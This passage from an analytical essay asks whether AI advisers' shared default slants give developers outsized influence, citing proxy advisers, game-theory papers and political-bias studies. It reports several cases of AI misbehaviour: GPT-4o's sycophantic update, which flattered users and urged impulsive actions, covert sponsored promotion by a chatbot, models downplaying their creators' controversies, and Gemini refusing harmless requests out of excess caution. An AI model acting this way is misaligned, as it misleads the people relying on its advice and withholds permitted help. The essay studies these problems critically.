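0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.58

So human advice on shareholder votes may well be about as uniform as in the last row of the table. It is hard to believe the same of advice to Senate aides, who would have asked different colleagues, lobbyists and friends.

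An AI adviser gives many aides the same defaults, and other companies' models may have similar ones, but its ρ is not necessarily close to 1, because its answers also depend on the question and on who seems to be asking. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, ChatGPT accommodated its users so much that it suggested almost the same average donation as the human advisers. This is one of the few direct comparisons of human and AI advice on the same decision, and it supports the sceptics, at least for models that accommodate people this readily.

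### Who can change a shared slant, and how fast?

Nobody chose most of the slants that human advisers share. Groupthink at the IMF developed among its staff, and law clerks lean liberal because of thousands of separate decisions about careers and hiring. An AI developer, by contrast, can deliberately change a default and give the new version to every user. An assessment of how much developers could tilt decisions, as well as how much they do so today, has to include this potential influence.

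Human institutions usually change more slowly than AI advisers. The economics course took 23 years to reach almost half of federal judges. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) listed new reviews of financial stability and of how problems spread between countries, but these came after the crisis. Hackenburg and colleagues' tests showed that GPT-4o became considerably more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025, though OpenAI was apparently not aiming for this.

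Proxy advisers can change almost as fast as AI developers. ISS supported 61% of environmental proposals in 2024 and 15% in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. Glass Lewis's support fell only from 25% to 19%. Investors voted on fewer environmental proposals in 2025, and perhaps on weaker ones, so ISS's standards may have changed less than its rate of support. Still, such a steep fall in one year is hard to reconcile with the idea that human slants always come from education and change slowly.

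Clients and politicians can also push these firms to break up a common slant. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop giving a single "house" recommendation on each vote and instead offer views oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025) describes two pressures behind the decision: a growing split between American and European investors, and criticism from Republican politicians.

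Meridian's *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) reports that Glass Lewis has postponed the change to September 2027, so it will not affect companies whose financial year is the calendar year until spring 2028. ISS already had separate guidelines for union funds, public pension funds and socially responsible investors when Choi and colleagues wrote. It has since launched research without recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (2025).

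Tailored advice lowers ρ if clients choose different views. In *Glass Lewis to Replace Benchmark Guidelines With Tailored Proxy Voting Policies* (2025), Cooley expects fewer waves of opposition driven by a single benchmark. But Glass Lewis will still write all four reports and choose the facts in each, so it will keep the kind of influence that Choi and colleagues attribute to advisers that supply information.

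Some investors are leaving proxy advisers for AI. JPMorgan's asset management arm has replaced outside proxy advisers for American companies with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses about 3,000 annual meetings, according to Winston Taylor's *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (2026). Its own staff still decide how to vote. Wells Fargo has replaced the proxy adviser ISS with an internal platform that uses technology from Broadridge, an investor services company. The two firms together manage more than $7 trillion, according to *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026).

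Here AI could make advice less alike, because each investor can give its tool its own criteria. It could also make advice more alike if many investors build tools on the same few models and leave a lot to the defaults. Mondaq already advises companies to consider how AI models will read their disclosures when writing them, which suggests that corporate lawyers expect the models' tendencies to matter.

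The first voting results can't settle this. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, but the number of proposals also fell, so support may have risen because the remaining proposals were better. Glass Lewis is also merging with Clarity AI, a firm that supplies sustainability data and AI tools (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*), so it may soon be hard to say which proxy advisers count as human.

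### Can people still turn to a rival human adviser?

A rival adviser is no protection if hardly anyone consults it. Egan-Jones and Proxy Governance, two smaller proxy advisers, often disagreed with ISS, but Choi and colleagues found that their recommendations were associated with less than 2% of the vote once ISS's recommendation was taken into account. Similarly, some economists warned of a financial crisis, but governments mostly didn't listen to them.

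Senate aides are better placed than small investors in this respect because they can ask a lobbyist from each side and know who pays the lobbyists. Knowing the direction of a slant helps a lot. If an aide expects a lobbyist to overrate a bill by about 10 points, the aide can subtract 10 points. But if all the aide knows is that an AI adviser might lean by 10 points in either direction, the aide can do little except trust it slightly less. Human advisers often have an employer or a reputation that reveals their slant, although shared assumptions like those at the IMF are harder to spot.

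The human baseline may also change as people use AI more. If the committee colleague starts asking the same AI adviser, the colleague's advice will carry some of its slant. An aide who then compares the two will be reassured by how similar they are, and a researcher who measures the baseline at that point will underestimate the AI's net influence. The right comparison is with what the colleague would have said without the AI, which gets harder to observe every year.

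### Could an AI adviser be less slanted than the people it replaces?

On some questions, an AI adviser could probably give better advice than human advisers do. In Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment, human advisers with a bonus at stake led many investors to the worse fund, whereas GPT-5 mini nearly always picked the better one when nobody told it which to promote. An AI adviser with no commission, career to protect or client to win over lacks some common human reasons for bias, though its developer could introduce new ones. It is less likely to avoid errors that a whole profession shares. A model trained on what economists wrote in 2006 would probably have repeated the IMF's mistake.

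An AI that is less slanted than every human it replaces can still have more influence on the overall result. Suppose that 1,000 aides each asked a colleague with a slant of 12 points, half of them in favour of the pandemic bill and half against. With a weight of 0.4, each aide moved by 4.8 points. If the bill's distance from the cut-off again varies evenly between 50 points below and 50 above, the colleagues changed about 48 memos, adding the bill to 24 and removing it from 24, for no net change. If all the aides then switch to an AI adviser that leans towards the bill by only 4 points, each moves by 1.6 points. Only 16 memos change, but the bill is added to all 16.

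| | Slant of each adviser | Memos changed | Net gain for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleagues, half on each side | 12 points | 48 | 0 |
| One AI adviser | 4 points | 16 | 16 |
| Human colleagues, all in favour | 8 points | 32 | 32 |

Almost every aide in the first row would get better advice by switching to the AI, but this would give a developer an influence over the Senate that no colleague had. In the last row, where human advisers share a slant, switching would halve the tilt. The more realistic row probably varies by field. Shareholder voting looks more like the last row, while the justices, who choose clerks to suit themselves, are closer to the first.

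## When does competition between AI advisers cancel their slants in theory?

If the aides replace their colleagues with several AI advisers from rival companies, not just one, opposing slants might cancel again. Sceptics who trust competition can cite *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which proves mathematically that, under certain conditions, someone who consults several slanted advisers can do as well as someone whose adviser shares their aims exactly.

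They model the market as a game:

1. Each company fixes how its model will respond in any conversation.
2. The user sees how the models behave, consults them and makes a decision.
3. The user and the companies each get a payoff, which depends on the decision and on facts the user didn't know, such as whether a treatment works.

Each company in this game cares about what the user decides, whether or not the user took its model's advice, and doesn't care about subscriptions. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, situations in which no company could do better by changing only its own model.

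The result depends on a condition about everyone's aims. Let u be the value of an outcome to the user, and U₁, U₂ and so on its value to each company. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every decision and every state of the facts

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

Here c is a constant that doesn't affect which option is best, and ε is the largest mismatch. Some mix of the companies' aims must come close to the user's. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull. With three companies, it is a triangle with one company's aims at each corner, and the user's aims must lie inside or near it.

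### Two drugs with different makers

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose that for one patient drug A is worth 60 points and drug B is worth 70, and that each company adds 20 points to its own drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
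| Value to the doctor | 60 | 70 |
| Value to the maker of A | 80 | 70 |
| Value to the maker of B | 60 | 90 |
| Average of the two companies | 70 | 80 |

The average rating is 10 points too high for both drugs, so drug B still leads by the correct 10 points. Unequal slants can also cancel. If the maker of B added only 10 points, a weighted average with one-third of the weight on the maker of A and two-thirds on the maker of B would raise both drugs by 6.7 points.

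Now suppose that both companies add 20 points to drug A. Each then values drug A at 80 and drug B at 70, and any mix of their values gives the same scores. Adding a hundred more companies with the same slant would not help. The best choice of c leaves drug A 10 points too high and drug B 10 points too low, so ε is 10. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 2ε, or 20 points. That bound offers no protection, because a company with a 20-point slant would never pick a drug more than 20 points worse for the patient even if it wrote the prescriptions itself.

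Real advisers could have both slants that differ and slants they share. For example, two models might favour different drugs while both underrating physiotherapy. This theorem gives no reason to expect competition to correct the shared slant.

Even if the companies have opposing slants, each must also care somewhat about the patient. If both cared only about sales, the average of their preferences would rate the two drugs equally and would not reflect the doctor's aim at all.

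### Why a company would offer honest advice

In any equilibrium, either company could make its model honest, and the doctor would then follow it and choose well. Since neither company wants to do this, each must value the current outcome at least as highly as the honest one. The average of their values must then also be at least as high as it would be under honesty. This average is the doctor's own aim plus a constant, so she does at least as well as she would with an honest adviser.

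If the match is only approximate, the error enters once for each of the two outcomes, which gives

user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned adviser − 2ε

The doctor does well because, if she didn't, at least one company would gain by giving her better advice. She doesn't have to work out the weights or average the recommendations.

Consulting advisers with opposite slants isn't enough to cancel the slants, as Collina and colleagues show with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the two lawyers' aims add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict in two-thirds of cases, which is no better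 than convicting everyone. In equilibrium, where each lawyer responds to the other, the judge would always be right.

AI developers may be more like the lawyers who ignore each other. A company that doesn't know about its model's slant, or doesn't track how users combine its advice with a rival's, has no reason to make the correction the proof relies on.

### What a single adviser can do

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies the same kind of game without competition. A user wants to answer a series of yes-or-no questions correctly. The only adviser knows the answers and wants the user to answer yes as often as possible.

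Applied to the Senate aide, suppose that 30% of bills deserve support and the adviser wants the aide to support as many as possible. Without advice, the aide's best policy is to reject every bill, which is right 70% of the time. The adviser recommends all the good bills and three-sevenths of the bad ones:

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

It therefore recommends 60% of bills, half of which are good. An aide who knows this loses nothing by following the recommendations. The aide is still right about 70% of bills, made up of the 30% that are good and recommended and the 40% that are bad and rejected, but now supports 60% of bills instead of none.

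Yachbes and Tardos prove that this kind of adviser never improves the user's accuracy when the questions are unrelated. When the questions are related, the user answers at most 1.5 times as many correctly as without advice. In their best example, with six related questions, the expected number of correct answers rises from 3.1 to 3.9, or about 1.26 times as many. Discounting the advice doesn't help the aide here, because the aide already knows about the slant and responds rationally. A rival adviser might help, but they leave that case to future work.

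### What must the user be able to judge?

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of their result, which make different demands on the user:

| How the user consults | What the user must know or do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the models, before each decision | Know how every model behaves, question each in the best way and draw the right conclusions | Within 2ε of a perfectly aligned adviser, if one honest adviser could reveal the best option |
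| All the models, with imperfect choices | Tell each model honestly how good every option currently looks, then usually pick the better ones | Close to the best possible decision, with extra losses for estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| One model, chosen after a trial | Measure how good the decisions are that each model leads to | Within 2ε of a perfectly aligned adviser |

The first version is far too demanding for an aide with a memo due that afternoon. The second seems closer to how people behave, but it requires the user's and the advisers' information to overlap in a particular way, and its guaranteed limit on conversation length is impractically high. By the paper's formulas, a user choosing between two options would need about 60 trillion rounds to guarantee a 90% chance of estimating each option's value to within a tenth of the scale. This is a worst-case figure, and real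 conversations may well converge much sooner.

The third version is the closest to ordinary use, since many people stick to one chatbot and many employers choose one for their staff. It also doesn't assume anything about how much an honest adviser could teach the user. But the user has to compare the quality of the decisions each adviser led to, not how pleasant or convincing the advice was, and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. When an employer runs the trial, competition serves the employer's aims, which may differ from those of the staff or the public.

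Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. It assumes that companies would find an equilibrium, which is a strong assumption because equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games.

### One model for everyone, or one for each user

The first theorem assumes a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims. The result then depends on whether companies can treat users differently, for example through a chatbot that remembers each user, or must offer everyone the same model.

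Suppose there are two companies and two users. The first company would like the first user to be well informed, but cares more about keeping the second user uninformed. The second company has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each company must offer one public model, whatever helps one user helps the other, so both companies prefer to reveal nothing and both users get useless advice. If the companies can personalise their models, the first informs the first user, the second informs the second user, and both users do well.

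Collina and colleagues prove that, when models are personalised, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser if two conditions hold. Each company's aims must split into separate parts for each user, and each user's aims must be close to a mix of the parts that concern them. The aligned adviser in this comparison has only the information that all the relevant companies have, so competition might not make a company reveal what it alone knows.

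A new user with unusual aims can't undo this guarantee for existing users unless everyone uses the same model. In one example, a company tells its only user everything, then reveals nothing once a second user joins, because it wants the new user to stay uninformed. A shared model is safer if each company's aims are a mix of its users' aims and the company can give advice that is best for all of those users at once.

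This complicates the sceptics' hope that developers will have less influence when customers choose an adviser's character. In these models, personalisation helps users only if they can tell which company's personalised advice serves them best. Users also can't learn much about a personalised adviser from other people's experience of it.

### Do users' aims lie between those of real models?

Collina and colleagues tested their condition on American opinion polls, using answers from individual people and nine language models. For each person, they looked for the mix of models that best predicted their answers to questions left out of the fitting. The best mix consistently matched people better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models. This is decent evidence that the models' opinions differ in useful ways. However, the researchers used each person's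 answers to find the mix, so the test shows that a better mix exists but not that competition would produce it.

They also simulated people who try to match one set of judgments and fall short in different ways, by giving a model 100 rephrasings of one instruction and asking it to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of these versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a similar test on film ratings, the reduction was over 70%, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. Squared error exaggerates the gain a little, since a 52% reduction makes the typical error only about 31% smaller.

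The simulations of competition were small, with five or six advisers and at most nine options. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and often better. In most cases, adding just a second adviser helped considerably. But the researchers calculated the equilibria and assumed a user who always picked the best adviser, so these results are weak evidence of how real companies and users behave.

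The second paper repeated the poll test for demographic groups. In the comparison by political ideology, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match. Across all the comparisons, the hardest groups had errors 5–20% above the average. Competition among models like these would therefore probably cancel less of the slant for a very conservative aide. Both papers measured average errors, but the theorems depend on the worst case, so the true guarantees would be weaker than these fits suggest.

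### How independent are different models' mistakes?

Slants that nobody intended could still cancel if companies all aimed at what users want and missed in different directions. Collina and colleagues show that the average of enough such models will be close to the user's aims, as long as their errors are independent. With 10 options and 10 possible states of the facts, their formula guarantees a mismatch of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability, once there are

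ln(2 × 10 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 415 models

Fewer models might be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies make the leading ones. If the models' errors are correlated, even 415 models may not be enough, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share, just as it didn't with human advisers.

Measured errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that errors are more correlated between more accurate models. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link.

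*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who followed their majority vote would have scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for a user who relied on the best single model.

These figures can make models look more alike than they are, because they leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes them. Suppose two models both get 10 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 8. On another 20 questions, only one of them is wrong. They agree on 80% of their joint errors, but on this measure they share only 8 of 30 failures, or 27%.

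There is less evidence on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six questions, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model tended to be confident. The sample was too small to rule out chance. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites a finding that comparably accurate frontier models disagree on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions, so they are not copies of one another.

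All of these studies measured errors on questions with right answers. Models could make the same mistakes about Colombian law but have different priorities for health bills, or the reverse. The opinion polls come closer to testing slants, and they suggest that models differ, though not enough to match everyone's views equally well.

Correlation between models also makes a second or third opinion less informative. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, but the user sees the same agreement. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. An aide who makes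 this mistake will give more weight to a slant when all three models share it than when only one expresses it.

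## Which defaults have customers forced developers to change?

A company may change a default that annoys its customers before they leave for a rival. AI companies have done so several times, sometimes within days. Sceptics can cite these cases whether or not the conditions of the theorems about competition are met.

The best-known early case involved images rather than advice. Google's Gemini app began to generate images of people in February 2024. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the app went viral for historically inaccurate images, which showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people. Google paused the feature that week, about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) explained for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people but had not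 allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Google began to bring back images of people only at the end of August, six months after the pause, and Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reports that paying users got them first.

OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o within days of its full release on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The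 restoration took about a day.

But customers had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it. It has since promised to block launches over this kind of behaviour even when user trials look good.

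When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the old default, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, though it withdrew the model again in February 2026. The protest was effective, but users wanted a familiar manner of answering, which is not necessarily a less slanted one.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it would publish Grok's standing instructions so that users could see any changes. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's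 answers* reports that xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then on 15 July brought back a version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

| Default | Who objected | First correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users, once the images went viral | Within days of going viral | Images of people returned after six months |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users, experts, former executives | Two days after full release | Old version restored, tests for sycophancy promised |
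| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users attached to it | Within days | Paying users had it until February 2026 |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users of X | Quickly | xAI promised to publish its instructions |
| Grok's "politically incorrect" answers, July 2025 | Users of X | Within days | A similar instruction returned on 15 July |

Most of these faults were visible in a single answer, so one screenshot could start a scandal. Grok's general political tilt was harder to show in a screenshot. Fortune (2025) reported in July that users were complaining of a shift to the right, after Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental". xAI withdrew the instruction that had led Grok to praise Hitler, but its next changes moved Grok further to the right.

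We also can't tell from the table how often customers correct a slant, because it includes only defaults that people noticed. For that we need a slant that researchers measured whether or not anyone complained.

### Have customers corrected political slant?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that for 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, which were close to neutral on average.

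When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Hall acknowledges that answers may seem neutral to users without being accurate. But if customer pressure were strong, companies should have quickly made such a small change to their models' instructions, since customers preferred the results.

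A year later, most of them apparently hadn't gone far enough. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took 200 questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts and collected answers from five companies' models. They also had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, write answers that argued for one side or gave each side a paragraph. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own position on some of the issues and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 100:

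| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 64 | 70 |
| Gemini, default | 62 | 69 |
| GPT, default | 60 | 72 |
| Llama (Meta), default | 59 | 70 |
| Grok, default | 60 | 61 |
| GPT, both sides | 68 | 69 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 47 | 75 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 74 | 48 |

The two groups approved of the balanced answers almost equally, so liberals' higher ratings of most defaults probably don't just reflect a greater liking for AI. The openly liberal answers produced a gap of 28 points between the groups, compared with 12 for GPT's default and 6 for Claude's. If the gap grows in proportion to the slant, GPT's default leaned roughly two-fifths as far as the openly liberal answers did, and Claude's about a fifth.

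Switching from GPT's default to the balanced answers would have raised approval by 8 points among conservatives and lowered it by 3 among liberals. If OpenAI's users were split equally between the two groups, average approval would have risen. Sceptics can reply that the slant was moderate and varied by issue, since most defaults pleased conservatives more on questions such as school vouchers. They can also say that few people choose a chatbot for its politics. That is probably true, but it means customers put little pressure on developers to change the slant.

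AI companies at least test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of bias, but that figure covers all of its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, for which it gave models pairs of requests that differed only in the side they took, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. Anthropic scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness and GPT-5 at 89%.

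A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still have a slant, because the test mainly measures whether the model helps both sides equally when asked. An aide who doesn't tell the model which side to take will get whatever slant it has by default. Stray and colleagues also object that the companies' tests don't use human ratings and reduce every dispute to the American divide between liberals and conservatives. In their data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with that divide.

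### Does a government buyer correct a slant or substitute its own?

Stray and colleagues link the companies' interest in neutrality partly to a very large customer, the federal government. In July 2025 the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

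A rule like this could correct a slant if it applied equally to both sides. A model that quietly favoured conservative positions would break it as clearly as one that favoured liberal ones. But the order gives no example of a conservative slant. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and cites the Gemini images, which Google had withdrawn 17 months earlier. The buyer also decides what counts as neutral. A company that wants to keep its contracts therefore has a reason to worry more about slants the administration dislikes than about those it shares.

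There is little sign so far that the government has removed the liberal slant or replaced it with its own. Ten months after the order, the defaults of four of the five companies in Stray and colleagues' study still leaned liberal. The study can't rule out an effect, since the slant might have been larger without the order, and agencies may use versions that the researchers didn't test. The order bans only intentional slants, so it doesn't cover those that training produces by accident.

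If the pressure did work, it would reduce the developer's influence, but not necessarily the total influence on decisions. If a company adjusted its general model to suit the administration and the Senate aide used that model, the aide's memo would lean towards the views of the executive branch, which the senator is supposed to hold to account. A procurement test that both parties had agreed on in advance would be safer. One candidate is Stray and colleagues' measure, which is based on finding the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides, although people can approve of a wrong answer.

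### Do slants follow readers or owners?

Sceptics have a strong precedent in newspapers. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro scored American dailies by how closely their language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. A paper that wrote "death tax" counted as more Republican than one that wrote "estate tax". They also estimated which slant would have been most profitable for each paper, given its readers' politics. Readers' preferences explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less.

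If AI advisers work the same way, developers have much less influence than they seem to have, because their customers' views determine the slant.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the owner of 20 local papers can give each town the slant it wants, while a chatbot usually has one default for everybody. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit every preference of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. When customers want opposite things, a company can choose among many positions that annoy each group about equally. As chatbots adapt more to individual users, they may become more like local papers.

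Grok is the best evidence that owners can influence an AI's answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different standing instructions that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could evidently change Grok's answers quickly, but without precise control over their political direction.

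Many of the changes to Grok followed Musk's own complaints. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns (WUSF, 2025).

A sceptic could reply that Musk was serving his customers. In June 2025, he promised to fix an answer about political violence after an X user criticised Grok as too progressive. xAI also offered businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, and that version answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. Selling a conservative chatbot on X and a neutral one to businesses is roughly what one would expect from Gentzkow and Shapiro's findings. The fertility answer is harder to explain this way, because probably few customers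 were asking for it.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found similarly mixed evidence when it compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer release was more willing to answer conservatives' questions about abortion, and its answers had shifted toward Musk's publicly stated views. The audit does not show why Grok changed. Grok was also the only system tested that adapted its answers about guns to the user's position on abortion. A company that cared only about spreading its owner's views would have no obvious reason to adapt answers this way.

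Even if Musk is an exception, the Grok case shows that a developer can change its model's answers within days by rewriting the instructions. Before xAI did this, users in Westwood and colleagues' study saw its models as the second most left-leaning, so Musk's views had not shaped the default by themselves.

### What does customer pressure miss?

A slant costs a company customers only if they notice it and mind it enough to leave:

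share of customers lost = share who notice × share of those who leave

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, 15% of readers noticed bias when a chatbot promoted books covertly. If one in ten of those readers had left, the shop would have lost 1.5% of its customers. The chatbot raised sales of sponsored books by far more than that, so the shop would have had good reason to keep the covert promotion.

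This formula leaves out communication between users. Sceptics can rightly point out that one person who exposes a slant can warn millions, as happened with Gemini's images. That works less well when a slant appears only as a pattern across many answers. Westwood and colleagues needed 180,126 comparisons to measure one, and Hall says that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. Developers can also easily change a model's standing instructions without telling anyone. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes to Grok's instructions in one week of July 2025 and warns that users may mistake the effects of such instructions for traits of the model itself.

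Companies have the strongest motive to keep a slant that favors them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their creators. Users who ask about a company's record rarely know what the answer left out, and few will check by asking several rivals' models the same question.

Some slants reach people who aren't customers of the company responsible. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a bill restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". More frequently revised Wikipedia articles show less bias. Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since around April 2026, so it lacks this form of correction. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000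 times by March 2026. People who encounter its slant through another company's adviser may not know where it came from or whom to complain to.

### What if customers like the slant?

Customers may also reward a harmful default. In their 2026 experiments on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues had people imagine being in the wrong in a dispute, or discuss a real conflict they had with someone with a chatbot. People usually rated answers that took their side 9–15% higher in quality than answers that did not, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the sycophancy that harms people also brings them back.

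Their survey of 11 existing models from seven developers supports this. They tested the models on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. These developers compete with one another, but competition had not made candid advice normal.

The experiments probably overstate how much people want flattery. The alternative answers all disapproved of what the person had done, with no neutral version, so people who disliked those answers may still have welcomed tactful criticism. The experiments also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did. The complaints about GPT-4o show that many users object once flattery becomes obvious, but companies could still flatter people more subtly.

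The sceptics have better evidence on political answers. In Stray and colleagues' study, people's approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side, so a company loses little goodwill on average by being balanced. The loss was larger on the most divisive issues. On abortion, for example, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers, mostly because people objected to the other side being included at all. A company that wanted to please everyone on that subject would tell each user what they already believed.

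Sycophancy doesn't fit the critics' case against developer influence well, because an adviser that agrees with everybody doesn't move them all in one direction. But it shows that customer satisfaction is poor evidence of good advice. A default may also harm people who aren't customers. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on X within days. The users who requested those images had no complaint, and most of the pressure on xAI to restrict the feature came from governments and regulators.

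### How much freedom do competition and customers leave?

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a shorter version of MacAskill and Davidson's argument, gives several reasons to think that companies will keep considerable freedom over defaults. One is that the constraints are loose, since companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Another is that users often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks whom to vote for may have only weak views about the candidates or how to approach the question, and would accept many kinds of answer.

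People can notice that a default is seriously harming their decisions, and switch, only where they get feedback, which a vote or the aide's memo rarely provides. A sceptic therefore can't safely infer that these differences matter little from the fact that customers tolerate them. Forethought adds that only a handful of companies may lead the market, and that if AI progress is very fast, customers may not have time to punish choices that have only a small or moderate effect on profits.

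Forethought also argues that some changes would do a lot of good at almost no cost to the company. Users might be mildly annoyed when an adviser encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to leave. Market pressure is weakest for rare events such as constitutional crises. If one conversation in ten million concerns a disputed order from a head of state, how the model handles it has practically no effect on the company's revenue, but that conversation could matter more than all the others.

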